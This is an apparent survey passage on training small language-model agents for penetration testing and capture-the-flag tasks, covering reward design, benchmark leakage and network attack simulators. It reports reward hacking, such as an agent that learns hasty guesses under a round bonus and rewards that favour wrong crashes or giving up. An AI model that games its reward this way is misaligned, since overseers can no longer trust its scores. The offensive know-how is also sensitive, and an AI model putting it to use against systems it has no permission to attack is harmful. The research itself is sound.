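The researchers also changed GRPO to subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing would have removed the scale of the rewards, so in a group of eight successes, the small cost bonus would have had as much effect as a large one. In timing tests before the reinforcement learning stage, 99% of successful attempts had a cost of 272 seconds or less, which puts their weighted cost bonus between about 0.05 and 0.1. Among these, a fast success earns at most about 0.05 more than a slow one, compared with 1 for succeeding at all.

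### Why the round bonus rewarded hasty guesses

Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on 76% of attempts on the selection hosts. This is slightly above the 73.2% in the ablation because it comes from a training run with a different random seed. The researchers then trained with each reward for 1,000 steps and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, with 100 attempts per checkpoint.

At the best checkpoints, success was 88% with the outcome reward alone, 90% with either bonus and 87% with both. By the end of training, it had fallen to 83% with the outcome reward alone and to 75% with the round bonus, slightly below where it had started. Success held up best with the cost bonus. Success on the training hosts stayed high throughout with every reward while it fell on slightly different hosts, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

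Normann and colleagues interpret the decline under the round bonus as reward hacking. The agent came to favour short attempts and lost the longer cycles of testing and recovery that unfamiliar hosts require.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose that careful inspection takes ten rounds and gains root 90% of the time, while acting on the first plausible clue takes two rounds and gains root 75% of the time.

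| Reward | Careful inspection | Hasty guess |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| With round bonus | 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 0.75 × 1.9 = 1.43 |
| With cost bonus | At least 0.90 | At most 0.75 × 1.1 = 0.83 |

The round bonus makes the guess the better choice even though it fails more often, but the cost bonus is too small to do so. The round bonus also has a loophole, because a model can run many commands in one round. In one successful run, PrivEsc-LLM made nine inspections in its first round. When time is counted, each of those commands adds to the cost.

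The pressure to hurry also grows as training goes on. If the model succeeds on 95% of attempts at every host, all eight attempts succeed in about two thirds of its groups. The outcome reward has no effect in those groups, but the round bonus still favours the fastest attempt as strongly as before. Rushing may barely lower the model's success rate on training hosts, where it has learned which clues tend to be useful, but the same shortcuts can fail on hosts with different passwords and file names.

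Normann and colleagues conclude from these results that a reward should penalize cost rather than rounds. They may be right, but the ablation doesn't separate the type of bonus from its weight. The round bonus had a weight of 1 and the cost bonus a weight of 0.1, so a round bonus with a weight of 0.1 might have been harmless too.

The differences between the best checkpoints are also too small to rank the rewards. A model with a constant true success rate of 85% would score about 90% on the best of ten independent 100-attempt tests by luck alone. It would score 75% or lower on less than 1% of such tests, so the late decline under the round bonus is probably real. The fall from 88% to 83% with the outcome reward alone could be noise. Each reward had only one training run, and another run might have declined at a different point.

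The final model used the cost bonus and came from step 300, after about 24,000 attempts. Stopping there was a sensible precaution, although the training scores alone gave no reason to stop.

### Results on the test machines

Each model made ten attempts on each of the 12 test machines. The table gives the number of attempts that gained root within 20 rounds.

| Model | Successes (120) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
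| Qwen3 4B, before training | 49 | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after supervised fine-tuning | 95 | 79.2% |
| PrivEsc-LLM, after both stages | 112 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63 | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97 | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 119 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 100% |

Supervised fine-tuning added 46 successes and took about 1 hour 40 minutes on four high-end graphics processors. Reinforcement learning then took about 11.5 hours and added another 17, cutting failures from 25 to 8.

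Reinforcement learning produced the largest gains on two machines. Before it, the fine-tuned model had guessed a weak root password in 5 of 10 attempts and exploited one of the scheduled jobs in 4 of 10. PrivEsc-LLM solved both machines every time. GRPO learns most from tasks with success rates near 50%.

Neither ablation applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model. That model had a success rate of 40.8%, so many groups would probably have contained a success, and the warm start may not have been essential for every family. It was probably most useful for the families that the original model almost never solved.

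Within five rounds of exchanges with the machine, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in 78.3% of attempts, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. A round can contain many commands, so succeeding in fewer rounds does not necessarily mean doing less work.

PrivEsc-LLM's 93.3% is only loosely comparable with the human tester's 75%, because the tester had one session of about five minutes per machine and no practice on thousands of similar ones. The tester's score may be slightly too high, though, since one of the nine successes relied on recognising a root password from an earlier machine.

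### Other prompts and repeat runs

Normann and colleagues later repeated the test with three system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model. They ran 240 attempts for each combination of model and prompt.

| Model | Detailed prompt | Prompt stressing efficiency | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 42.1% | 25.4% | 21.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 80.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
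| PrivEsc-LLM | 90.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |

The untrained model did best with the detailed prompt, which the researchers used for the main results, so a poor choice of prompt did not exaggerate the gain from training. The trained models needed the instructions much less, presumably because they had learned the routine that the prompt describes.

The repeat also suggests that the main result was slightly lucky, and that PrivEsc-LLM is very reliable on familiar families but not perfect. In the original 120 attempts, it failed only on the withheld machine. In the repeat, with the same prompt, it succeeded in 90.0% of 240 attempts, which means 24 failures. Each of the twelve machines had 20 attempts, so at least four of those failures were on machines the model had previously solved every time.

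Normann and colleagues estimate that the small model costs about $0.002 per successful escalation, compared with $0.18 for Claude Opus 4.7. The final training run cost $121 in rented computing, which the savings would repay after roughly 700 successes. The $121 excludes collecting the teacher's trajectories and running the ablations. The teacher is also a more natural comparison than Claude. It costs $0.14 per million input tokens, needs no further training and solved more of the test. PrivEsc-LLM is therefore useful mainly to testers who can't send data to an outside service.

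### The family the model never practised

All eight of PrivEsc-LLM's failures in the main test were on the machine with access to the container software. It solved that machine in 2 of 10 attempts within 20 rounds, and in 3 of 10 within 60. It succeeded in all 110 attempts on the other 11 machines, up from 95 after supervised fine-tuning.

The failed attempts show that some of the agent's skill did transfer. In every one, the agent noticed that it could use the container software and started working with it. In most, it became root inside a new container. It treated this as progress towards its goal but never used it to take control of the host. It kept starting containers and trying passwords until it ran out of rounds.

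So the agent found the weakness but failed to exploit it fully, the reverse of what Probst and colleagues observed in untrained small models. The habit of inspecting a machine thoroughly seems general enough to uncover a new kind of weakness. The later steps of the attack were specific to that kind of weakness, and training had not covered them.

This case also shows why the secret file is useful. A grader that only checked whether the agent had become root somewhere would have counted most of these failures as successes. Training on such hosts with that grader would have taught the agent to stop at the wrong container.

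A single withheld family is weak evidence about transfer in general. If the ten attempts are treated as independent, 2 successes give a rough 95% interval of 6% to 51% for the success rate on this machine alone. The fine-tuned model had solved it in 0 of 10 attempts. If reinforcement learning had made no difference, two successes across the 20 attempts would both have been PrivEsc-LLM's about 24% of the time. More attempts on this machine would narrow the interval but would not show how the model would do on a different unfamiliar weakness.

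The withheld family may also be unusually hard for a small model. Solving it requires understanding how a container relates to the machine that runs it, which has little in common with finding a password. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B both solved it in all ten attempts, and the human tester and one of the two automatic tools solved it in the tests by Happe and colleagues. But without a version of PrivEsc-LLM that had practised on this family, it is impossible to tell how much of the failure comes from the lack of practice and how much from the limits of a 4-billion-parameter model.

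PrivEsc-LLM solved the machine with unrestricted administrator rights in all ten attempts, even though no generator produced that weakness. This result is slightly more encouraging, but it shows transfer only to a similar, simpler weakness. The agent had practised spotting a restricted version of the same rights, which is harder to exploit.

A better test would be to train ten models, each without a different one of the ten families, and test each model on the family it was not trained on. This would give ten measurements of transfer instead of one, and the results from models trained on a family would show how learnable it is. At $121 per final training run, the computing would cost about $1,200. The generators make this experiment much easier to set up than it would be with archives of unrelated challenges.

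### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

Normann and colleagues think the failure on containers arose partly because reinforcement learning mostly amplifies behaviour the model already has, so an attack that was rare in the original model's training data and absent from the generated hosts is hard to recover.

They base this on *Echo Chamber* (2025), in which Zhao, Meterez and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on collections of mathematics problems. The solutions in each collection had a recognisable format, so the researchers could see which collection a model was imitating. During reinforcement learning, the model soon began writing nearly all its answers in one of these formats. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose sharply, but by the end its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly.

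The format that became dominant was usually, but not always, the most accurate one. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, and reinforcement learning shifted it to the second, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the training data in the first format, the new model shifted to that format instead and ended up less accurate. Reinforcement learning can therefore reinforce a less accurate way of answering if earlier training has made it common enough.

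Some of PrivEsc-LLM's results fit this account. The second stage helped most on machines that the model could already solve about half the time, making its success on them dependable. The account doesn't apply to the first stage, because supervised fine-tuning can give a student behaviour from its teacher that it would rarely produce by itself.

The container result supports the amplification view less than it appears to, because no training host allowed a container escape, so reinforcement learning could not reward one. Any learning method, even one that could create new skills, might fail on a kind of attack absent from its training. To test the amplification view, researchers would have to add container hosts to the second stage only. If the model almost never escaped at first but still learned to do so reliably, "amplification" would have to cover behaviour so rare that the term would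 explain little. If its success rate stayed near 20% after plenty of practice, the result would support the view.

Pass@k would also help, because PrivEsc-LLM's published success rates are all for single attempts. If the original 4-billion-parameter model could escape a container once in several hundred attempts, it would already contain the necessary knowledge, and training would only need to make escape more likely. The results in *Echo Chamber* itself are a reason not to assume a hard limit, since models trained on easier mathematics questions also improved on harder ones they had not trained on.

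## 2026: public training kits and rewards for partial progress

Normann and colleagues built their own training machines, which takes more time and expertise than most security teams have. In March 2026, Brown and Prashant presented a faster alternative at [un]prompted, a conference for security practitioners in San Francisco. Their talk, *Trajectory-Aware Post-Training of Open-Weight Models for Security Agents* (2026), introduced a public kit for training an open model with supervised fine-tuning and then online reinforcement learning. Aaron Brown, who works at AWS, released the code an hour before the talk.

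### Open Trajectory Gym

The kit's repository, vecna-labs' *Open Trajectory Gym* (2026), starts from the observation that open models can reason about a hard task but often fail to carry out the long series of tool calls needed to complete it. Users can plug in their own agent, model, tasks and reward. The featured example trains Qwen3.5-27B and tests it on Cybench.

The model first imitates expert trajectories. It then attempts live challenges and learns from the rewards with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a method closely related to GRPO. In RLOO, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts in its group. If capturing the flag earns a reward of 1 and one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each failed attempt gets −1/7. GRPO gives +2.65 and −0.38 for the same group. The ratio is the same, so within a group the two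 methods differ only in scale.

To get this loop to run, vecna-labs made 20 fixes to the training software it built on. Some were for faults that produced no warning, including one that excluded all of the model's output from the update, so a run could appear normal while the model learned nothing.

| Stage | Cybench tasks solved (40) | Average turns per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5 (12.5%) | 9.3 |
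| After supervised fine-tuning | 10 (25.0%) | 12.1 |
| After online reinforcement learning | 14 (35.0%) | 10.1 |

The harness stayed the same throughout, with at most 60 turns and 30 minutes per challenge, so the gain probably came from the change in weights. If the model lost no tasks along the way, nine changes in the same direction would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. The four-task gain from reinforcement learning is less certain, since four such changes would happen by chance 12.5% of the time.

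### Training and testing on the same challenges

The published commands for reinforcement learning and for the final evaluation both use the Cybench list of challenges. The kit includes a tool for dividing data between the two training stages, but the documentation does not mention holding out any challenges for testing. The run behind the results may have held some out. If it did not, the model was trained on the same challenges used to evaluate it, and its 14 solved tasks show how well it learned those challenges but are not evidence of transfer, even to new instances.

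The fine-tuning stage raises the same doubt, because the kit gathers its trajectories by running an agent on the benchmark. In one expert-level cryptography challenge that vecna-labs describes, the untrained model read the source code but never wrote a solver, and it ran out of memory at turn 26. The fine-tuned model wrote a working solver. vecna-labs credits this to a workflow learned from the expert trajectories, but a model trained on a recorded solution to this challenge would behave the same way.

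*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns about training and test tasks drawn from the same competitions, and calls for standard rules to keep them separate. One remedy for Cybench is to train four models, each on 30 of its 40 challenges, and test each model on the ten it has not seen. This would give a held-out result for every challenge without adding new ones.

### A 6% advantage for prompt optimization

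The kit's last stage automatically improves the prompt without changing the weights. It uses *GEPA*, in which a language model reads the records of its attempts, works out in words what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt to test. GEPA keeps several prompts with different strengths and combines their lessons. According to the kit's documentation, this stage outperforms online reinforcement learning by about 6% with 4 to 35 times fewer rollouts.

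vecna-labs most likely repeated the 6-point lead from *GEPA* as background. The vecna-labs results table has no row for an optimized prompt, and the figures closely match those in *GEPA*, which reports an average lead of 6 percentage points over GRPO across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. A lead of that size on Cybench would be two or three tasks, but the repeated finding is no evidence that more weight training on Cybench would have been wasted.

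Prompt optimization should still need fewer attempts because it can use the logs of failed ones. When every attempt in a group fails, a flag-only reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but the logs may show that the agent never opened an important file. One sentence in the prompt could fix that habit on every task. A prompt is less likely to help with a skill the model lacks.

This fits the prompt comparison by Normann and colleagues, in which a detailed prompt helped the untrained model far more than the trained one. But they wrote those prompts by hand, and an optimizer might have found a better one.

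### A crash instead of a flag

*CyberGym*, a suite of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, provides more direct evidence. The agent receives a project's source code and a description of one bug, and must produce an input that triggers the bug rather than recover a hidden string. The grader runs the input on the vulnerable and patched versions of the program, and the agent succeeds only if the vulnerable version crashes and the patched one does not.

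This check ties success to a particular bug, but it can make mistakes that a string comparison can't. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a general-purpose model trained on the same kind of task, notes that an incomplete patch makes the grader reject correct inputs, and that unrelated changes between the two versions can alter the verdict in either direction. The model's training reward instead requires the crash to match a reference report in both error type and location in the code. This method needs only the vulnerable version, but an input that triggers the right bug could still fail if the crash surfaces somewhere else.

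### Mastermind trains only the planner

*Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work on these tasks between two models. A planner, based on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes a strategy of up to 2,000 tokens that covers where to look, what kind of input to try and how to check it. An executor, whose weights never change, then carries out the strategy. After each attempt, the system records the strategy and the grader's feedback for the planner to use the next time it tries that task.

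In a preliminary test, GPT-5.4 mini solved 23.5% of tasks without a plan and 39.5% with a plan written by a model that had seen the patch and other answer material. Giving that material directly to GPT-5.4 mini raised its score only to 32.0%.

Training only the planner also makes reinforcement learning more practical. An attempt by GPT-5.5 took 6.8 minutes on average and processed 1.66 million tokens, but the update needs to cover only the planner's short strategy. Because the executor is not trained, it can be a commercial model whose weights are unavailable.

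Du and colleagues first fine-tuned the planner to revise its strategy based on earlier attempts, using trajectories from existing coding agents. They then trained it with GRPO on 260 tasks, with 16 strategies per task in two groups of eight. The planner received a different hint for each strategy in a group, such as suspecting a faulty length check or starting from an existing test file. The hints kept the strategies varied, but a strategy could outscore the others partly because its hint happened to suit the task. One pass through the training tasks took 4,160 executor attempts.

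### Eight levels of progress

Because full successes were too rare for GRPO to learn from, Du and colleagues rewarded the furthest milestone an attempt reached. If r is the milestone's points, the reward is

R = log(1 + r) + a small bonus for a short strategy − a penalty for timeouts or invalid output

| Milestone | Points r | log(1 + r) | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No meaningful progress | 0 | 0 | 0% |
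| 1. Found the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.41 | 16% |
| 2. Built a candidate input | 1.5 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3. Submitted it | 2.5 | 1.25 | 49% |
| 4. Server accepted it | 4.0 | 1.61 | 63% |
| 5. Program ran without crashing | 5.5 | 1.87 | 73% |
| 6. Caused the wrong crash | 8.0 | 2.20 | 86% |
| 7. Reproduced the target bug | 12.0 | 2.57 | 100% |

A flag reward would give nothing for any of the first seven rows. Under this scheme, a harmless input can earn 73% of the maximum reward, and a crash unrelated to the bug earns 86%. The 86% reward is generous because large C and C++ projects have dozens of reachable crashes, as *MiMo-V2.6* notes, and the hard part is finding the right one.

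Du and colleagues spaced the points to make the last step worth the most, but the logarithm largely cancels this. Going from a wrong crash to the right one adds 0.37, less than the 0.51 for building a candidate input at all. A hypothetical group of eight attempts illustrates the effect on training. One attempt fully succeeds, three cause the wrong crash, and four produce accepted inputs that crash nothing. The example ignores the length bonus and penalties.

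| Reward | Advantage of the success | Advantage of a wrong crash | Advantage of no crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success only | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Milestone points | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| Logarithm of the points | +1.72 | +0.69 | −0.95 |

Both milestone rewards encourage strategies that cause the wrong crashes. When no attempt succeeds, this may help the planner get closer to the bug or train it to produce any crash rather than the right one. In Pentest-R1, the rewards for valid commands carried a similar risk.

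The test results suggest that the planner did not settle for partial progress. Across three executors, each tested on 200 held-out tasks, tasks ending in a wrong crash fell from 62 with the untrained planner to 35 with the trained one, while full successes rose from 352 to 431. Nearly every task got past the first three milestones with either planner. If that was also true during training, most strategies in a group earned those early rewards, which then cancelled out in GRPO's comparison.

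### How much the trained planner added

The table gives the number of held-out tasks solved within eight attempts. "Revision" means that the executor received a summary of its earlier failures but had no separate planner.

| Executor | Eight independent attempts | Revision | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85 | 106 | 90 | 120 |
| GLM 5.1 | 109 | 134 | 117 | 142 |
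| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 154 | 145 | 169 |

Training the planner raised the number of tasks solved by 24 to 30 out of 200. The planner had trained only with GPT-5.4 mini, so the gains with the other two executors show that its strategies were not specific to that model. With GPT-5.5 as the executor, the first-attempt success rate was 47.0%, compared with 23.5% for GPT-5.5 alone.

The untrained planner, however, did worse than simple revision with every executor. The trained planner leads revision with all three executors, but by a smaller margin of 8 to 15 tasks, and the published 95% intervals for the two methods overlap in each case. A task-by-task comparison would measure the difference more precisely.

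Memory of earlier attempts helped a great deal. With GPT-5.4 mini, the trained planner solved only 91 tasks without access to previous attempts, six more than independent sampling. Revision alone added 21 tasks, and memory and training together added 35.

Du and colleagues did not test the planner after fine-tuning alone or train one with a reward only for full success, so their results don't show how much GRPO or the milestones contributed to the gain. They also split the data by individual task, so bugs from the same software project may appear in both the training and test sets.

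The grader slightly limited the scores, because on three of the unsolved tasks even the benchmark's reference solutions failed by crashing both versions of the program. The agents were also told after each attempt whether they had succeeded, which requires a patched version to compare against. The scores therefore apply to reproducing known bugs, and finding new ones would be harder.

### Improving the instructions alone

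*SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) improved agents on the same suite without changing any weights. The method revises a written guide that the agent consults while working. The model attempts a set of training tasks, then uses the log to trace each failure to advice that was missing from the guide, wrong or ignored. During this analysis it can consult patches and security advisories, so it learns from more than whether an attempt succeeded. The method groups the proposed corrections, adopts only those that several tasks support, and stops when new failures yield little new advice.

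With fewer than 200 training tasks, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 38% to 55%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 49% to 67.5%. The guides also worked across models. GPT-5.4-mini reached 65% with the guide written by GPT-5.4, ten points more than with its own.

The 17-point gain for GPT-5.4-mini is slightly larger than the 13 points that Mastermind's planner added to the same model's first-attempt score, which rose from 22% to 35%. However, the two studies tested the model under different conditions, and its starting scores were 38% and 22% respectively. Ullah and colleagues also made no comparison with reinforcement learning on the same model.

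Like SelfOp, Mastermind's trained planner writes instructions for a fixed model, but it writes a new strategy for each attempt, while SelfOp produces one guide for all tasks. Giving Mastermind's untrained planner such a guide would show how many of the 24 to 30 tasks required a change in weights. Until someone runs that test, it is sensible for a team with a few hundred tasks to try prompt optimization first, and the case for further weight training depends on what it adds to an optimized prompt.

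### A higher training reward with no clear gain

A developer who publishes as RSRS64 used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on simple CTF tasks and reported that the training had not clearly worked. The developer used only three of the nine tasks in the set, those the model solved some of the time, because every attempt in a group received the same reward on the others. Over about 70 steps, the training reward rose from roughly 0.75 to 0.82.

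An early evaluation with three attempts per task suggested a gain of 0.11, but the gain shrank to 0.03 with 16 attempts per task. The model card calls this a held-out evaluation, but the nine test tasks include the three used for training. Excluding those three separates improvement on the training tasks from transfer to new ones.

| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained tasks | 35 of 48 (73%) | 39 of 48 (81%) |
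| Six other tasks | 16 of 96 (17%) | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| All nine | 51 of 144 (35%) | 55 of 144 (38%) |

Results on the six untrained tasks did not change. The model solved each task either on every attempt or on none, so the 16 successes before training probably all came from one task. A test made up of such tasks can detect only a large improvement.

On the trained tasks, the rise from 73% to 81% nearly matches the rise in training reward. The model may have improved on these tasks, but 48 attempts are too few to tell. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from −8 to +25 percentage points, and reliably detecting a true gain of 8 points would take about 400 attempts before training and 400 after.

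Three attempts per task were far too few to distinguish a real gain from chance. Over nine tasks, a gain of 0.11 is three extra successes in 27 attempts. If results could vary only on the three trained tasks, an unchanged model would show a gain at least that large about 9% of the time. If the early figure covered just those three tasks, the gain was one extra success in nine attempts, which would happen by chance about 40% of the time.

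RSRS64 suggests that a generator of tasks at graded difficulties would help more than further training on the same nine tasks. *VAST* (2026), a collection of multi-step hacking environments on 81 topics, includes tasks at graded difficulties, but the study tested only supervised fine-tuning, not online reinforcement learning.

### Generated tasks and a misleading training score

The generator in *unix-ctf* produced a much larger gain. Its library contains 155 ways to hide a flag using Unix features such as file metadata or system logs. Researchers at Vmax kept 15 of these techniques out of reinforcement learning and trained Qwen3-8B on the rest with GRPO, for 40 batches of 64 attempts. One run started from the original model and another from a version fine-tuned on 492 successful Claude Haiku trajectories.

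| Model | Held-out techniques (225 attempts) | InterCode-CTF (100 tasks) | Highest training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26 | 23 | |
| GRPO only | 62 | 32 | +1.45 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 98 | 23 | +27.0 |

An attempt earned 15 points for each of the container's eight flags and lost one point per turn and per wrong flag. Partial progress meant finding some of the flags, and a program could verify each one. However, the turn penalty can reward giving up, because if no attempt in a group finds a flag, the one that ends soonest gets the highest reward.

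Both runs improved greatly on the held-out techniques, but some of these closely resemble techniques in the library. For example, the library contains several formats similar to one held-out compression format. Leakage may also have inflated the fine-tuned model's score of 98. The fine-tuning trajectories came from runs on the library, and a sample Haiku trajectory in the paper solves one of the 15 held-out techniques. If the fine-tuning data included such trajectories, the model had already seen some of the answers. The run without fine-tuning avoids this problem, so its rise from 26 to 62 is the safer measure of transfer.

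Choosing between the two runs by training reward would have selected the wrong model for InterCode-CTF. The run with far higher reward made no net gain on the benchmark, while the other gained nine tasks overall. That gain is uncertain because it combines 17 newly solved tasks with 8 lost ones, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. Normann and colleagues saw a related problem, in which success on their training hosts stayed high while success on held-out hosts fell.

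The Vmax researchers also corrected an early result. On one held-out technique, the untrained model had solved only 1 of 8 tasks, which made the fine-tuned and GRPO-trained model look five times better. In 30 new attempts each, the untrained model succeeded 8 times and the trained model 20 times, a smaller but still clear improvement of two and a half times.

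## 2024 to 2026: training attackers on networks

The training runs described so far gave the agent one target at a time, such as a challenge container, a Linux host or a program with a known bug. An intruder in a company's network faces many machines and usually can't reach the valuable ones at first. Researchers were training attackers for networks before they trained language models on capture-the-flag challenges, but they mostly used small, special-purpose models in abstract simulators. They began using language models in this work in 2024, and there are still few public examples.

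### What a network adds to a single container

An attacker on a network starts with partial knowledge, and a firewall may hide some machines until the attacker has taken over one in between. Stolen credentials matter more than in a single container, because a password from one machine may open another. A discovery can also become useful many commands later, which makes it harder to tell which commands led to success.

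Long chains of actions also make success rare. If an attack takes ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working, all ten work only 35% of the time. At 80% per step, the figure is 11%. The agent can retry a failed step, but that takes time and may alert a defender.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted language-model agents as attackers on the same networks with and without language-model defenders. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender, but none against the most effective defence.

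Networks are also slow to reset, because a program has to restore all the machines and their connections together. In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), Li, El Rami and colleagues trained an attacker on a small network of virtual machines. Its first 113 attempts took 35.5 hours, or about 19 minutes each. At that pace, the 24,000 attempts used to train PrivEsc-LLM would take more than 300 days on one copy of the network.

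### Simulation and emulation

An emulated range runs real software on virtual machines or containers. A simulated range is a program that keeps a list of facts about an imaginary network and updates the list when the agent picks an action such as "scan this subnet". Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) write in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* that simulation is easy to scale and needs less computing and set-up than emulation, but emulation is closer to a real network.

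An agent trained in simulation can learn the simulator's quirks. Hicks, Bates and colleagues warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) that such an agent can do very well in training but behave unpredictably on real systems. They wrote about defenders, but an attacker can fail in the same way.

CyGIL, the environment that Li and colleagues built at Canada's defence research agency, combines the two approaches. In its emulated network, the attacking agent started with one compromised machine and tried to take over the server that managed the whole network's accounts. It chose among 16 actions, each of which ran a real tool. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal and received a penalty for every action, which was larger if it lacked the information the action required.

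Training in the emulator took 7 to 20 days. Li and colleagues then built a simulator from the emulator's logs. When the agent takes action a after observing o, the probability that it next observes o′ is

P(o′ | o, a) = (times a led from o to o′) / (times the agent took a at o)

If the agent found a new machine in seven of ten tries of an action in the same situation, the simulator reveals the machine 70% of the time. The simulator can also join parts of different attempts into an attack that no single attempt completed. Three algorithms each learned the best attack in this simulator in 6 to 26 minutes on average.

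However, the simulator covers only what the logs contain. Ten days of random actions did not provide enough data. A complete training run did, but by then there was little time left to save. Li and colleagues therefore alternated between the simulator and the emulator. After about 37 hours, nearly all in the emulator, they had an agent that followed the best attack in all 50 test runs on the emulated network.

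Those runs used the same network as training, so they show that the simulator was accurate enough for this task, but not that the agent could attack a different network. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) sets up that harder test for another attacker that is not a language model, randomly splitting 30 network scenarios into 15 for training and 15 for testing.

CyGIL's method does not transfer directly to language models, which can write any command instead of choosing from 16. The logs would have no entry for most of those commands. Cyber-Zero used a language model to guess what such commands would return.

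### Hackphyr and the network game

NetSecGame simulates a network and describes it to the attacker as a short list of what it has found and which machines it controls. The attacker can scan a subnet, list a machine's services, exploit a service, look for data or send data out. In the published tests, every permitted action succeeded. The game therefore tests whether the attacker chooses sensible actions in a sensible order, and leaves out the technical work of an exploit.

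Rigaki, Catania and Garcia (2024), in *Hackphyr*, trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to play the attacker in a network security game. They used supervised fine-tuning on 1,641 questions and answers that larger models had written and the researchers had checked. They did not train on the game's reward, which is +100 for reaching the goal, −50 for getting caught and −1 for other actions.

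About 1,080 of the questions covered the game's rules and current state, 450 covered which actions were valid, and 113 covered the best next move. The answers to those 113 came from GPT-4's games on the smallest network, and the researchers kept only moves that had revealed something new. A model trained without the best-move examples won none of its 150 games on a larger network, while one trained on them and the questions about rules won 85%.

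The table gives the percentage of games won, first without a defender and then with one. The defender ends the game when it detects too many repeated actions or scans in a row.

| Attacker | Small network | More client machines | Three subnets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41.0 / 3.8 | 31.2 / 2.7 | 4.9 / 0.1 |
| Q-learning | 67.4 / 78.0 | 58.7 / 71.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Zephyr-7B, untrained | 30.5 / 3.0 | 23.7 / 3.3 | 1.8 / 0.6 |
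| Hackphyr | 94.0 / 59.8 | 89.1 / 44.0 | 50.3 / 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 / 83.3 | 100 / 53.3 | 82.4 / 36.4 |

The three-subnet network is the best test of transfer. Its layout was not in the training data, and the attacker had to take over a server in one subnet before it could reach the next. With no defender present, Hackphyr won about half its games there, compared with under 2% for the untrained model. This is good evidence of transfer from one network to another, but only within a game with the same rules and the same five kinds of action.

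The untrained model did worse than random choice on every network without a defender, largely because it made so many invalid moves (44% on the middle network). The version trained without the 113 good moves learned the format better, cutting invalid moves to 18%, but still never won.

Rigaki and colleagues write in the abstract of the journal version, *Building Adaptative and Transparent Cyber Agents with Local Language Models* (2025), that Hackphyr beat all the baseline agents. In the 2024 results, however, Q-learning, an older method that stores a value for each action in each situation, beat Hackphyr on the two simpler networks when they had a defender. Q-learning had an easier task, because it had 50,000 practice games and the machine addresses never changed. The language models' prompts also did not tell them to avoid the defender.

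The size of GPT-4's lead on the three-subnet network is uncertain. Rigaki and colleagues describe 150 games per model, but no whole number of wins out of 150 gives 82.4% or 36.4%, so those scores must come from a different number of games.

Hackphyr often failed by repeating itself. *AI Attackers in Your Pocket* (2025), a post from Stratosphere IPS, the group behind the model, describes long loops in which Hackphyr kept listing services and never moved on to exploiting one. A defender that watches for repetition would catch this behaviour.

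### An attacker and a defender trained together

Unlike Hackphyr, which never ran a real command, a 2026 student project at Stanford University used reinforcement learning to train language models on a containerized network of running services. The network had four deliberately vulnerable targets: a web server, a name server, a file server and a database. One agent attacked them while another tried to repair them, and both learned as they went.

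Both agents used the open model Qwen3.5-9B. A small additional policy chose a machine and a tool, and Qwen then wrote the command. The students trained the two parts with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a predecessor of GRPO that trains a second model to predict rewards.

The attacker's main reward came from a ranked series of achievements. The baseline was the same model, untrained, in the same network. The percentages are the share of attempts that reached each achievement or a higher one.

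| Rung | Value | Baseline | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stole login credentials | 0.5 | 5% | 71% |
| Ran commands on a target | 1.5 | 5% | 21% |
| Captured an ordinary user's flag | 3.5 | 2% | 21% |
| Captured a root flag | 8.0 | 0% | 3% |

The attacker earned only the difference in value between its new rung and its previous best. Moving from stolen credentials to a user's flag earned 3.0, and stealing the same credentials again earned nothing. The defender lost what the attacker gained and earned credit for closing vulnerabilities. There was also a small bonus for valid commands, with eight that ran cleanly earning 0.2 in total, compared with 0.8 in Pentest-R1.

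The students arrived at this design after earlier rewards had failed. A larger bonus for valid commands led the attacker to scan ports repeatedly, and a one-time bonus for stealing credentials led it to stop once it had stolen them. The final attacker captured more flags than the baseline but earned a lower average reward, because it attempted difficult steps that often failed instead of scanning safely.

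The trained attacker captured six user flags and one root flag, while the baseline captured one user flag. The attacker's percentages are consistent with about 34 attempts, so the rise in stolen credentials is clear, but the 3% for root represents a single success. That success came at only the fourth training update and may be due more to luck than to learning.

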